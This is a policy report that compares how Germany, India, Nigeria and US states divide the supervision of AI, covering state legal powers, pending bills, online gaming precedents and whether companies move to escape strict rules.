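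The Länder also objected on grounds of cost. The government had estimated their one-off costs at €28,000 in total, or €1,750 per Land, and the Bundesrat replied that this bore no relation to reality. That amount seems too little to set up a new supervisor, though the government's much larger estimate of yearly costs may cover some of the work. The Bundesrat also asked for a year's delay before section 2(6) took effect. The government refused, because the Federal Network Agency would have had to supervise Land bodies in the meantime. The EU's postponement has since given the Länder more than a year to prepare for the high-risk requirements anyway.

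Monsees and Fuß report that several Länder and data protection authorities resisted earlier, more centralised proposals because federal supervision of AI in Land policing and justice would infringe the Länder's autonomy. The government could reasonably object that it was now being blamed for a division that some Länder had wanted.

After the Bundestag passed the act, a Bundesrat committee paper (2026) recommended calling the mediation committee, which negotiates between the two chambers, to rewrite the act fundamentally. *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports that the attempt failed on 10 July. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's voting record (2026) shows that this Land opposed mediation.

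The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur 2026) announced on the day the act came into force that Länder may delegate their supervision of AI systems to the agency. The act has no clause that allows this, so a Land would probably need a separate treaty, and it would still have to deal with the constitutional objections.

### The data protection authorities

Germany's federal data protection commissioner and the Länder's data protection authorities already supervise how companies and public offices handle personal data. They were obvious candidates to supervise AI in policing, border control, courts and elections, because Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires countries to assign this to data protection authorities or to bodies that meet the same conditions of independence.

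The government chose a new chamber inside the Federal Network Agency over the data protection authorities. It argued that those authorities focus on fundamental rights, have no experience regulating products, might interpret the Act differently from the agency, and would compete with it for AI specialists. The last two arguments apply at least as strongly to 16 Länder supervising their own offices, but the government accepted those problems there because it thought the constitution left it little choice.

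The chamber's three members are the Federal Network Agency's president and two vice-presidents. The act forbids them to take instructions from anyone when they act as the chamber, and staff working for it answer only to them. But the digital ministry supervises the agency's other AI work, so the same three people must follow government instructions on some AI questions and decide others independently, including questions about the federal police.

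The Bundesrat asked whether this arrangement breaks Article 74(8), and the Left Party told the Bundestag's digital committee that it probably does. The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber meets the EU's conditions. The chamber's legal guarantees are strong, but its members, unlike a data protection commissioner, have a second job in which they work with ministers every week, and they might still hesitate to embarrass those ministers.

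The data protection authorities keep their powers under data protection law, and market surveillance authorities must involve them when a case concerns those powers. The draft gave the federal commissioner 4.6 new posts for this cooperation, about a tenth of the number it gave the Federal Network Agency. The Greens wanted the data protection authorities to write binding data protection guidelines for the other supervisors, but the committee rejected their motion. Each Land can still choose its data protection authority to supervise AI in the Land's own offices. For policing, the EU's independence conditions also bind the Länder, so the data protection authority is the simplest choice.

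### A Land police force buys face recognition

Suppose that in January 2028 the police in Saxony buy a system that compares faces in recorded video with photographs of wanted people. A private company in Munich developed it, and the Bavarian police use it too.

The company has to document the system, test its accuracy and ensure that people can oversee it properly. As the act is worded, the independent chamber in the Federal Network Agency supervises the company, because the system is high-risk and meant for law enforcement. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaking these requirements.

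The authority Saxony has named supervises how the Saxon police use the system. Saxony's data protection commissioner separately checks whether the police may process the faces at all. To identify people in real time in a public place, the police would also have to qualify for one of the narrow exceptions to an EU ban and normally get advance approval from a court or an independent authority.

Suppose the Saxon authority finds that the police are arresting people solely because the system reported a match. Before it can order them to stop, it must inform the body that supervises the police, normally the interior ministry, and give it a chance to comment. The act lets an authority skip this step in an emergency with most public bodies, but not with law enforcement. The authority also can't fine the police, because the act exempts public bodies from fines. Its main enforcement power is to order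 the police to restrict or stop their use of the system.

If Bavaria's authority thinks the Bavarian police use the same software properly, the police can keep using it. The authority may be right, since the two forces may have different procedures. But if both forces arrest people on a match alone, a wrongly identified person's protection depends on which Land they are in. The coordination centre can try to persuade the two authorities to agree, but it can't decide for them.

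A defect in the software is easier to deal with nationally. If the system misidentifies women far more often than men, the chamber can order the company to correct it or take it off the market, which would affect every police force. The German authorities must also share relevant findings with one another, so a problem that Saxony discovers should reach the chamber. Divided supervision may even help here, because more authorities are looking at the same product.

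### A frontier developer releases a risky model in Berlin

Suppose instead that an American developer releases a new model from its Berlin office, and outside researchers show that it gives expert-level help with biological weapons. The AI Office can demand the developer's safety tests, evaluate the model, and order the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model from the European market. If the developer has breached its duties, the Office can propose a fine for the Commission to impose.

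The AI Office would still supervise the model, with the same powers, if the company had released it from Munich, Paris or San Francisco instead of Berlin, as long as it offered the model in the EU. The company therefore couldn't find a more lenient AI Act supervisor by moving to another Land.

The Federal Network Agency can't order the developer to fix the model. KI-MIG covers only AI systems, and the Bundestag committee's list of German authorities' tasks leaves out the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. German authorities become involved when someone builds the model into a system. BaFin would supervise a bank that uses it to assess borrowers, and the authority named by Berlin would supervise a public school that uses it to grade essays. Berlin's data protection commissioner could act if the model revealed personal data, but that would not stop the model from giving advice on weapons.

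German federalism therefore has little effect on the supervision of frontier models. The Länder do not each need a team that can test for biological weapons risks, and a developer does not face 16 interpretations of its safety duties. But Germany also lacks the backup that overlapping authority provides in the United States, where 42 states joined a subpoena to OpenAI. If the AI Office misses a dangerous model or hesitates to act, no German authority can enforce the model rules in its place. An independent scientific panel can send the Office an alert, but the Commission decides whether to act.

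## What can states in India and Nigeria do about AI?

Germany can leave the regulation of frontier models to the EU. India and Nigeria have no equivalent body above them, so their own constitutions determine who may regulate these models. Article 248 of India's constitution gives Parliament the exclusive power to legislate on subjects the constitution does not list, while Section 4(7) of Nigeria's leaves such subjects to the legislatures of its 36 states.

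Indian states have little legal power over AI as such, while Nigerian states have a great deal. Indian states have nevertheless been far more active, though mostly in attracting investment. No Nigerian state appears to have made a binding AI rule.

### The listed powers that touch AI

Abhivardhan and Singh (2025), in *Government with Algorithms*, point out that India's constitution, written in 1949, gives the states no power specific to AI. But most laws about AI also concern an older subject. A rule on AI diagnosis concerns health, and a rule on detectives' use of face recognition concerns policing. The Indian and Nigerian constitutions assign many of these older subjects to the national government, the states, or both.

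| Subject | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Anything not listed | National | States |
| Telephones, broadcasting and similar communication | National | National, except states' own broadcasters |
| Trade across state borders | National | National |
| Police | States | National |
| Public order | States | Both |
| Public health | States | Mostly states |
| Labour | Both | National |
| Betting and gambling | States | States, because it is not listed |

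When a law touches several subjects, Indian courts ask what it is mainly about, a test they call "pith and substance". Karnataka, home to the technology hub Bengaluru, could probably punish people who use deepfakes to start a riot, because public order is a state responsibility. It would have more trouble defending a law that required developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. The state could call this a public health law, but a court would probably decide that it mainly regulates software used across India, which only Parliament may do.

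In India, both Parliament and the states can legislate on labour, education and criminal law. If their laws conflict, Parliament's prevails unless the president has approved the state's. The president acts on the advice of the national cabinet, so a state that wants to depart from national law in effect needs the national government's permission. States have more freedom on shared subjects where Parliament has not legislated. Karnataka's 2025 law on gig workers, for instance, requires delivery and taxi platforms to tell their workers about automated systems that affect their earnings or working conditions.

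Nigerian federal law also overrides conflicting state law, but only if the National Assembly had the power to pass it. The Assembly can't gain power over a subject outside the constitution's legislative lists by legislating on it before the states do.

### Indian states mostly promote AI

Maharashtra adopted an AI policy on 29 April 2026, and Goa released a draft policy the same day. Kawale (2026), in *Multiple states roll out independent AI policies to drive investment, jobs*, lists several others. Odisha issued guidelines in March for using AI in its public services, and Telangana announced a 10-billion-rupee fund for start-ups in 2025. Most of the policies focus on training and investment incentives.

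Maharashtra's AI policy is typical in its aims, though larger than most. According to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026), the state wants to attract 100 billion rupees of investment (roughly $1 billion), train 200,000 people and help create about 150,000 jobs. Governance is one of the policy's seven pillars. But a cabinet policy is not a statute and can't create an offence, so a developer that ignores it can lose at most a subsidy.

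The Indian state of Kerala gave P.K. Kunhalikutty an AI portfolio on 20 May, and Tamil Nadu gave one to R. Kumar a day later. Outlook Business reported doubts about whether the appointments would change anything. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the software company Infosys, said that states have long had IT ministers and that none got a budget large enough to make a big difference. Priyank Kharge, Karnataka's IT minister, preferred a general technology portfolio because an AI ministry might have to change again if AI becomes redundant. Others thought a minister could at least coordinate training and regulation, which may be right, but ministers can't enforce safety rules until those rules are written.

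The states' earlier record partly supports the sceptics. Abhivardhan and Singh reviewed the AI programmes of five states in 2025 and found that many had no timetable or clear budget. One programme in Karnataka supported at most 200 students.

An Indian state's authority over AI is strongest where the state itself uses it. In April 2026, police in Gujarat launched NARIT AI, a tool that advises officers on law and procedure in drug cases. An officer who follows wrong advice might search someone unlawfully and lose the case, or jail an innocent person. Gujarat could require a lawyer to check the tool's advice, or publish how often it is wrong, without the Union government's permission. These measures would be a modest form of AI regulation and would carry few legal risks.

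### Karnataka's draft and its limits

Karnataka has gone further than the promotional policies. In April 2026 its State Policy and Planning Commission drafted a bill on social media and digital safety that would bind companies. Platforms would have to label AI-generated content and act on harmful content within 24 to 48 hours. A new state authority would supervise them, with deepfake tracking and real-time monitoring dashboards. The bill would also penalize misuse. Khaitan & Co say it would be the first state framework of its kind. The state's legal department was reviewing the draft in the spring for introduction in the monsoon session, and the bill does not appear to have become law.

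The Union government already regulates much of this area. In February 2026 it amended its rules for online intermediaries, such as social media companies, to cover what it calls synthetically generated content. The amendment requires labels on this content and gives intermediaries three hours, down from 36, to obey a takedown order from a court or the government. In April the IT ministry proposed that the label stay visible for as long as the content is on screen.

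Suppose an AI-generated video seems to show a mob attacking a temple in Bengaluru. Karnataka's police can investigate whoever made it under ordinary criminal law. An authorised officer can also notify the platform that the video is unlawful under the Union's Information Technology Act, and the platform then has three hours to act. Karnataka's draft would also let ordinary users report the video and expect action within a day or two. That is slow for a riot, but it might help someone whose face appears in a fake nude picture and who can't get an official to take up the case.

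The draft's weak point is its supervision of platforms. Parliament's Act shields a platform from liability for what users post if the platform follows the Union's rules. If Karnataka's authority fined a company that had followed those rules, it would remove protection that Parliament had granted, and communications is a Union subject. The state would argue that it was keeping public order. Courts would probably accept that argument for penalties on people who spread deepfakes to provoke violence, but be more doubtful about a state regulator telling a global platform how to moderate content.

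None of this would cover the dangers that the American frontier laws target. A company could label every image it generates and answer every complaint on time, and its newest model could still help someone design a virus.

### The Union changes its mind about an AI law

Until recently, India's Union government did not want an AI law. Its AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, set out voluntary principles for companies, and in December 2025 it still said it preferred to rely on existing statutes as far as possible. In March 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law against misuse of AI, and on 9 July S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation (Nadkarni, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*).

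In mid-August the form and scope of the law were still undecided, and India appears to have no AI statute as of early December 2026.

Existing law doesn't settle whether chatbots count as intermediaries, which would give them the same protection from liability as social media platforms. When a member of parliament asked about this, the junior IT minister answered that it depends on the service and on what the system does. A company that runs a chatbot therefore can't be sure whether the rules on synthetic content apply to it.

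The Union's most specific controls come from bodies that each cover one field. Since April 2026, the securities regulator has required stock exchanges to test retail investors' trading algorithms and to be able to cut off the algorithms' orders immediately. The national Election Commission gives the orders about deepfakes, even in state elections. In April 2026, during elections to state assemblies including those of Kerala and Tamil Nadu, it told platforms to act within three hours on misleading AI-generated content that it reports to them.

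In April the Union also set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, chaired by the IT minister, to coordinate policy and look for gaps in the law. Its members come from central ministries and agencies, including the economic and security departments. Khaitan & Co's account of the membership lists no state governments, although the states run the police, public hospitals and most public schools that will use AI.

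India's Parliament could give states a larger part in a future AI law. Under Article 258 of the constitution, it can assign duties to state officials even on subjects where the states may not legislate, and the Union must then pay the extra costs. An Indian state that took on inspections for the Union would therefore have a stronger claim to funding than Germany's Länder, which asked for money to supervise AI and did not get it. The state would still need qualified inspectors, and Abhivardhan and Singh doubt that Indian agencies, regulators or courts have the technical expertise that the government's plans assume.

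### Nigeria's bill

Nigeria's federal government has been trying to pass the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill. Most of the bill concerns electronic contracts, digital signatures and online public services, but one chapter would put AI under the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), whose approval government IT projects already need.

The National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* would impose duties on "artificial intelligence agents". The term means any person or organisation that develops, sells, operates or otherwise provides an AI system for use in Nigeria, including public institutions and foreign companies. It does not refer to autonomous software. These agents would have to assess and manage risks, keep records that allow an audit, reduce discrimination and permit human oversight where a system could seriously affect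 people's rights.

A company's duties depend on how risky its system is, but the 2025 text contains no risk classes. NITDA "may" create them by regulation with the minister's approval, considering factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, how autonomous the system is and how vulnerable the affected people are. Adaramola reads the bill the same way in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*. If NITDA never issued the classes, each company would have to judge for itself which precautions were proportionate, and NITDA would struggle to prove it wrong.

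The text may have changed since the 2025 version, which has 58 pages. THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Shuaib Salisu, described a 78-page document in Lagos in July 2026. He said the bill sorts AI into "about four or five" categories with different requirements. If the statute fixed these categories, companies would know more about which requirements applied to them, but NITDA would need the National Assembly to revise the categories as models improved.

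Under the 2025 text, the agency could demand documents, carry out inspections, accredit auditors and require audits. It could also suspend activities involving an AI system that poses "imminent or serious risks", a power that California's attorney general lacks under SB 53.

The maximum penalty is the higher of two amounts:

max(₦10 million, 2% × the company's gross revenue from Nigeria in the previous year)

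Ten million naira is about $7,300 at Adaramola's exchange rate, and the percentage-based fine is larger once Nigerian revenue passes ₦500 million, or about $367,000. A developer that earned $10 million a year in Nigeria would risk a $200,000 fine, a fifth of California's maximum for one violation and far below the EU's maximum. NITDA could also order the company to compensate victims and give up its profits from the violation. The fine alone would not deter a large foreign company, but a suspension might if the company wanted to stay in the Nigerian market.

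Accountability Lab Nigeria, a civil society group, asked legislators to delay the bill for more consultation. It objected that the minister and the agency would get wide discretion without adequate checks. The minister could give NITDA binding policy directions. Independence matters because the government is an enthusiastic user of AI, and NITDA would be judging risks that it also takes itself. allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026) notes that NITDA's own plans include using generative AI to write first drafts of regulations and "agentic" AI to coordinate work between departments.

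### A bill that is always weeks from passing

The bill has apparently not become law. The Senate gave it a second reading on 8 July 2025, according to News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance* (2025). In November the National Assembly Library Trust Fund's *Digital Economy Bill Poised for Presidential Assent* (2025) announced that it would go to President Bola Tinubu that week. APA News reported that NITDA's director general then expected passage in March 2026. Salisu spoke of "weeks or months" in June (The Guardian Nigeria's *Senate to pass digital economy bill for e-governance, amend cybercrime act*) and of a few weeks in July. As of early December, there is no public record that the president has signed the bill.

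The bill was delayed partly because, Salisu says, he had to amend it again in 2026 to match a United Nations convention on cybercrime. The current National Assembly's term ends in June 2027, and unfinished bills normally lapse, so time to pass it is running short. An earlier federal AI bill, from 2021, never passed.

Nigeria also has rival federal AI bills. One would create a National AI Commission, and another would make foreign companies that train models on Nigerian data pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue into an AI development fund. If several passed, a developer could face overlapping regulators even if no state passed an AI law.

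Until an AI law passes, the most relevant protection is in Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023. Section 37 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing, including profiling. Where exceptions apply, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), an opinion article, argues that algorithmic profiling largely falls outside what the Act can enforce. This goes too far as a description of the text but is closer to the truth about practice. The federal data protection commission reported that many organisations seem to ignore the requirement for a human decision, and called this "quite notorious in credit scoring".

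### What Lagos could do

Lagos, Nigeria's commercial capital, is the state with the longest record of fighting the federal government over its powers. It could make AI rules today, but neither Lagos nor any other state appears to have made binding ones.

Suppose an app in Lagos uses AI to decide who gets a small loan, and it rejects a market trader because it confused her with someone who defaulted. She can invoke section 37 of the Nigeria Data Protection Act and complain to the federal data protection commission. The federal government regulates banks, but states license moneylenders, so Lagos could require licensed moneylenders to have a person review every contested refusal. It could set similar requirements for private clinics that use AI to read scans, and for its own schools and offices.

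The states' role could grow. THISDAY reported in July that President Tinubu had set up a working group to introduce state police forces. Vendors will eventually offer face-recognition software to governors who have police forces. Nigerian states currently have the legal power to regulate AI but no rules, which is almost the reverse of Karnataka's position.

It is hard to say why Nigerian states have done so little about AI. A state government that is short of money for clinics may reasonably give AI rules low priority, and some states may be waiting to see what the National Assembly does. Federal law has not stopped them, since there is no federal AI statute for state rules to conflict with.

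### What online gaming suggests

Both countries have recently fought over who controls online gaming. Like AI companies, gaming companies can serve customers everywhere from any location, and the constitutions' drafters did not foresee either industry.

Indian states acted before the Union to restrict online games played for money. Tamil Nadu banned them in 2021, including rummy and poker, and the Madras High Court struck the ban down that August. Karnataka passed a similar ban, which its own High Court struck down in February 2022. The states had relied largely on their power over "betting and gambling", and the courts held that this power covers games of chance, while rummy and poker are games of skill. When Tamil Nadu passed a new bill, its governor, whom the Union appoints, sent it back and questioned whether the state could pass it, so the legislature had to adopt it a second time. In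 2023 the Madras High Court upheld the new act for games of chance but removed rummy and poker from the ban.

Tamil Nadu did better with narrower rules. In June 2025 the same court upheld the state's requirements that players prove their identity and that companies stop real-money games between midnight and 5 a.m. The state had evidence of addiction and suicide, and the court accepted that Tamil Nadu could regulate a trade that affected public health.

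Two months later Parliament superseded all of this by banning online money games throughout India, whether they depend on skill or chance, with up to three years in prison for people who offer them. The bill was introduced on 20 August 2025, and the president signed it on 22 August. Gaming companies challenged the act, partly because India's constitution assigns betting and gambling to the states, and in September the Supreme Court took over the cases from the high courts.

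The Union's legal position looks stronger on AI than it was on gaming. The constitution expressly gives states power over gambling but not over AI in general, so Article 248 appears to give that power to Parliament. A state's AI rule is more likely to survive if, like Tamil Nadu's night-time limits, it targets a particular harm, is supported by evidence and rests on a power the constitution lists for states. Limits on companion chatbots for teenagers might meet these conditions, but a general duty to prevent catastrophic risk probably would not. Parliament could also override even a valid state rule within a week if it chose to legislate.

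In Nigeria, by contrast, the states won. Lagos challenged the federal National Lottery Act of 2005 in the Supreme Court in 2008. On 22 November 2024 the court held unanimously that lotteries and games of chance are not on the list of federal subjects. It struck the Act down everywhere except in the Federal Capital Territory around Abuja, where the National Assembly makes the laws that a state would make elsewhere. During the 16 years the case lasted, federal and state authorities both claimed the right to license gaming companies.

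The lottery ruling is consistent with the court's earlier decisions. The court treated town planning as a state matter in 2003 and hotel licensing as one in 2013, but in January 2024 it ruled against Lagos over the state's waterways because the constitution lists major inland waterways as federal. So the outcome depends on whether the constitution lists a subject as federal, and the need for a single national rule doesn't seem to matter much.

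Nigeria's constitution does not list AI as a federal subject. Lagos could argue that NITDA, the federal IT agency, has no authority to supervise a locally built program that sorts patients in a Lagos hospital, and would have a good chance of winning. The federal government has a stronger case for regulating foreign models. When an American developer sells a chatbot to Nigerians, the sale is foreign trade, which is a federal subject, and the service arrives over federally regulated networks. The constitution also lets the National Assembly coordinate scientific and technological research, which might cover the training of models.

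A court could reasonably divide the bill along these lines, leaving NITDA to regulate imported AI and the states to regulate purely local uses. That would be sensible if the states had rules ready, but otherwise patients in the Lagos hospital would lose their only AI regulator. Federal legislators could avoid the problem by amending the constitution, but two-thirds of the state legislatures would have to agree. Federal legislators have meanwhile been promoting a new online gaming bill, arguing that games played across state borders need federal regulation. If it passes and a state challenges it, the ruling will be a good guide to how courts would treat a federal AI law.

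### Little frontier oversight at any level

In India and Nigeria, neither the national government nor the states do much to supervise frontier models, so there is little supervision to divide between them. No law in either country requires a developer to publish a safety framework, assess whether its model could cause mass casualties, or report losing control of it.

On 26 April 2026 CERT-In, the Union's computer emergency team, warned that advanced AI tools can find software flaws and carry out complicated attacks with very little human help. It told organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours and train staff to recognise AI-generated fraud. This is sound advice for potential victims, but it doesn't apply to the companies that build the tools. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, a Union research body, develops tests and risk assessment methods suited to India, but it has no regulatory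 power over developers.

India's rules on reporting security breaches are stricter than those in the American frontier laws. Since 2022 CERT-In, the Union government's cybersecurity agency, has required companies to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours, including unauthorised access to their systems, even if nobody has been hurt. If thieves copied a model's weights from a server in Hyderabad, the company would have to report the theft to CERT-In. But CERT-In would receive the report as a cybersecurity matter and might not learn what the stolen model could do.

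The Union can also block online services on grounds such as national security and public order, as it did with TikTok in 2020. It could presumably block a chatbot that was helping people plan attacks. The states can request a block but cannot order one. A block stops law-abiding users more reliably than determined criminals, who can use foreign networks, and it gives the Union no information about how the developer tests its models.

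India's publicly supported developers are probably still well short of the frontier. By late July 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million hours of time on AI chips for 237 projects, Nadkarni reports. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a fair assumption for advanced chips during training, the total is

9.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

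Together, all 237 projects would use about an eighth of the computing needed for one model to count as a frontier model under American law. Maharashtra plans to offer at least 2,000 chips, which would take about four years to reach that threshold. A private Indian company with its own data centre could reach it sooner. For now, though, both countries mainly need to influence models that foreign companies have already built. How they would enforce an order against a developer with no office in the country is a separate question.

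Nigeria's bill would give regulators more tools for overseeing AI than anything India has enacted. NITDA could put the most capable models in its highest risk class, require an audit by an accredited auditor and suspend a model that failed. However, the 2025 text contains no computing threshold, does not mention catastrophic risk and requires incident reports only from companies in its supervised testing programme. The agency would have to write nearly all the rules that matter for frontier models and find people able to apply them. An allAfrica article calls for officials who can tell a plausible explanation from a cleverly designed dashboard, which is difficult even for a lending app and would be harder for a frontier model.

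Federalism so far explains little of the delay in passing AI laws in either country. India's Union government has always had clear authority over frontier models but for years chose not to use it. Nigeria's federal government has doubtful authority over some kinds of AI, but the bill has stalled in the National Assembly without any court or state blocking it. The division of powers could start to matter once the laws exist. In India, it would probably keep states from adding their own frontier rules, even if the Union's were weak. In Nigeria, a state or a company could spend years disputing whether NITDA may act at all.

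## Do AI companies escape strict states?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters, or kept a whole model out of a state, because of a state AI law. Companies sometimes leave out individual features in strict states, and they put a lot of money and effort into pushing for weaker laws.

### When leaving pays

A company can escape a state's location-based rules by moving out, without losing any customers, but it can escape market-based rules only if it stops serving the state.

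Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company makes $1 billion a year in profit from one state, and a new market-based rule there costs $20 million a year to obey. The company would still make $980 million a year by staying, and would lose all of its profit from the state by leaving. Leaving would make financial sense only if the rule cost more than 50 times as much.

An AI developer that leaves a state would lose what its customers there pay, minus the cost of serving them. The developer may be losing money overall because training is so expensive, but this hardly affects the decision, since leaving one state doesn't make training cheaper.

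The company could also make a separate version for the strict state. Suppose the rule forces a change that customers dislike. Changing the product everywhere would lose the company $100 million of the $7 billion a year it makes in other states, while a separate version would cost $30 million.

| Choice | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Leave the strict state | $7.00 billion |
| Change the product everywhere | $7.88 billion |
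| Change it only in the strict state | $7.95 billion |

Here the separate version wins. If it cost $300 million instead, the company would make only $7.68 billion that way and would do better to change the product everywhere. In general, a company leaves only if

C + min(S, L) > P

where P is its profit from the state, C is the cost of complying there, S is the cost of a separate version, and L is the profit it would lose elsewhere by using the strict version everywhere.

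*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules affect products sold outside Europe, describes the same two decisions, first whether to stay in the strict market and then whether to sell one version or two. Companies are more likely to stay if their customers there will keep buying the changed product. They are more likely to sell one version if customers elsewhere don't mind the change, or if the strict market is large compared with the rest.

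A company that didn't care about publicity or lawsuits might also stay and break the law, because SB 53's fines are far smaller than the hypothetical $20 million.

### Races to the bottom and to the top

The fear that states will compete by weakening their rules comes partly from company law. The state where a company incorporates sets the rules for how directors must treat shareholders, even if all the company's offices are elsewhere. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from incorporation, and most of the largest American companies incorporate there. In 1974 the law professor William Cary accused Delaware of leading a "race for the bottom" by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, so managers had reason to incorporate in states with good law. Scholars still disagree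 about who was right.

Credit cards are a clearer example. In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a national bank may charge customers in other states the interest rate that its home state allows. South Dakota abolished its cap on interest rates in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit card business there from New York. Delaware soon copied South Dakota. A state with a strict cap could no longer protect its residents from higher rates charged by banks based elsewhere.

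In both examples, the law let a company choose one state's rules and follow them everywhere it operated. AI companies usually can't do this. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that California's AI laws apply according to where users are, not where the company is registered. The three frontier laws define developers by computing power and revenue, so a company doesn't escape the definition by moving to Texas.

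States could still create a race to the bottom by accident. If they accepted compliance with any other state's frontier law to spare developers duplicate work, a developer could choose the weakest law, much as Citibank chose South Dakota. States could prevent this by accepting only laws that meet a minimum standard.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that developers in Europe may similarly choose whichever country's regulatory sandbox seems least strict. Each EU country has to provide a sandbox, which is a programme in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision.

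The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite of a race to the bottom in *Trading Up* (1995). He called it the "California effect", after the state's car emission standards, which manufacturers and other states came to follow. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later listed five conditions for a similar "Brussels effect". The government must have a large market, the ability to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and it must be hard for companies to sell different versions of a product in different markets.

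California, home to about one in nine Americans, meets the condition on size. Steve Padilla, a state senator who has worked on chatbot laws, told Tech Policy Press that a state that large can set standards affecting the rest of the country. Smaller states have much less power. If the invented company's $8 billion profit were spread evenly across the population, about $930 million would come from California, $170 million from Massachusetts and $14 million from Wyoming. A rule that cost $20 million a year would drive the company out of Wyoming but not the other two.

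It is less clear that California meets the conditions on enforcement and strictness, because its emergency office has little experience with AI and SB 53 lets developers choose their own safeguards.

### What a frontier developer can split

A developer can't sensibly train a separate model for one state, because doing so might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also can't limit security against theft to one state, because thieves who copy the model's weights in Virginia have the same model that Californians use. A state that forced a developer to improve its training methods or security would therefore protect the whole country.

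Developers can write a separate safety framework for each state, but they have little reason to act differently in each. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework specifically to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its voluntary safety policy alongside it. A company still tests the same model whichever state a framework is for, and anyone in Ohio can read what California requires it to publish. Companies can more easily treat states differently when incident reports are confidential, because they can send a report to California and tell Ohio nothing. The California effect is therefore much weaker for reporting to officials than for publishing.

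Chatbot features are the easiest part to vary by state. A company can use a user's internet connection to estimate their location and switch a feature off there, although some users will disguise where they are. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that forbids a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 from 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A company could remove these features only for minors in New York, but it might remove them for every minor in the country if it worried that other states would soon pass similar laws.

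In its lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida asked the court in September to temporarily order the company to keep minors off ChatGPT, limit the chatbot's human-like features and stop developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, notes that OpenAI could respond by changing ChatGPT nationwide, tailoring it for Florida or withdrawing some services there. Those options would satisfy the first two requests but not the third. OpenAI doesn't develop a separate model for Florida, so an order restricting development would apply to the models it builds for all its users.

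### Self-driving cars moved out once and stopped everywhere once

Uber is the clearest example of an AI company escaping a strict state. On 21 December 2016, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 Uber self-driving test cars because they lacked permits. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona the next day. Arizona required no special permit for self-driving cars, according to *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (Somerville and Sage, 2016). CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016) quotes Uber as saying it was pleased to have the support of Arizona's governor.

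Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because a person sat behind the wheel and supervised the car. The dispute wasn't about money, since a permit cost only $150, but a permit would also have required Uber to report crashes and the occasions when the human driver had to take over. Uber gave in fairly soon and got a California permit in March 2017, but it kept testing in Arizona.

In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board put most of the blame on the distracted human driver and Uber's poor safety practices, but it also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. A California permit might not have prevented the crash, because California also relied mainly on a human driver to intervene. Still, Uber's move to Arizona had shifted some of the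 danger to people in a state that oversaw testing less closely.

Uber could move because it was only testing cars, so leaving San Francisco didn't mean permanently giving up passengers there. A frontier developer could likewise run a risky internal test from an office in another state and still sell the finished model to Californians. If California tried to control how developers test unreleased models, this would be the most likely way around the rules, especially since the state would struggle to defend rules about conduct in Texas.

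Waymo, a robotaxi company, reacted very differently to a California order in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

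Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five areas, three of which (Phoenix, Miami and Austin) are outside California. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV's order did not apply in those cities. Waymo kept operating on California's ordinary streets, so it neither left the state nor moved its freeway business to a more lenient one.

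Waymo had reasons of its own to stop, so the California effect may be weaker than it looks. The company had already suspended freeway rides in May because of construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. A car that misreads a closed lane in California will probably misread one in Arizona, and a fatal crash in Arizona would have been disastrous so soon after California's warning. Waymo said it stopped elsewhere to "evaluate our performance". The order may have worked mainly by drawing attention to a defect the cars shared.

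The same could happen with frontier models, whose defects also appear in every state where they are used. But the DMV issues Waymo's permit and can restrict it within days, while SB 53 gives no official comparable power over a frontier model.

### Features missing in Illinois

Illinois has required companies since 2008 to get written consent before they collect measurements of someone's face, and it lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Companies can't easily get written consent from strangers who pass a doorbell camera. Google's Nest cameras can recognise people their owners know, but this feature is unavailable in Illinois, according to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*. Biometric Update reports that Amazon's Ring withholds a similar feature in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, because of biometric privacy laws.

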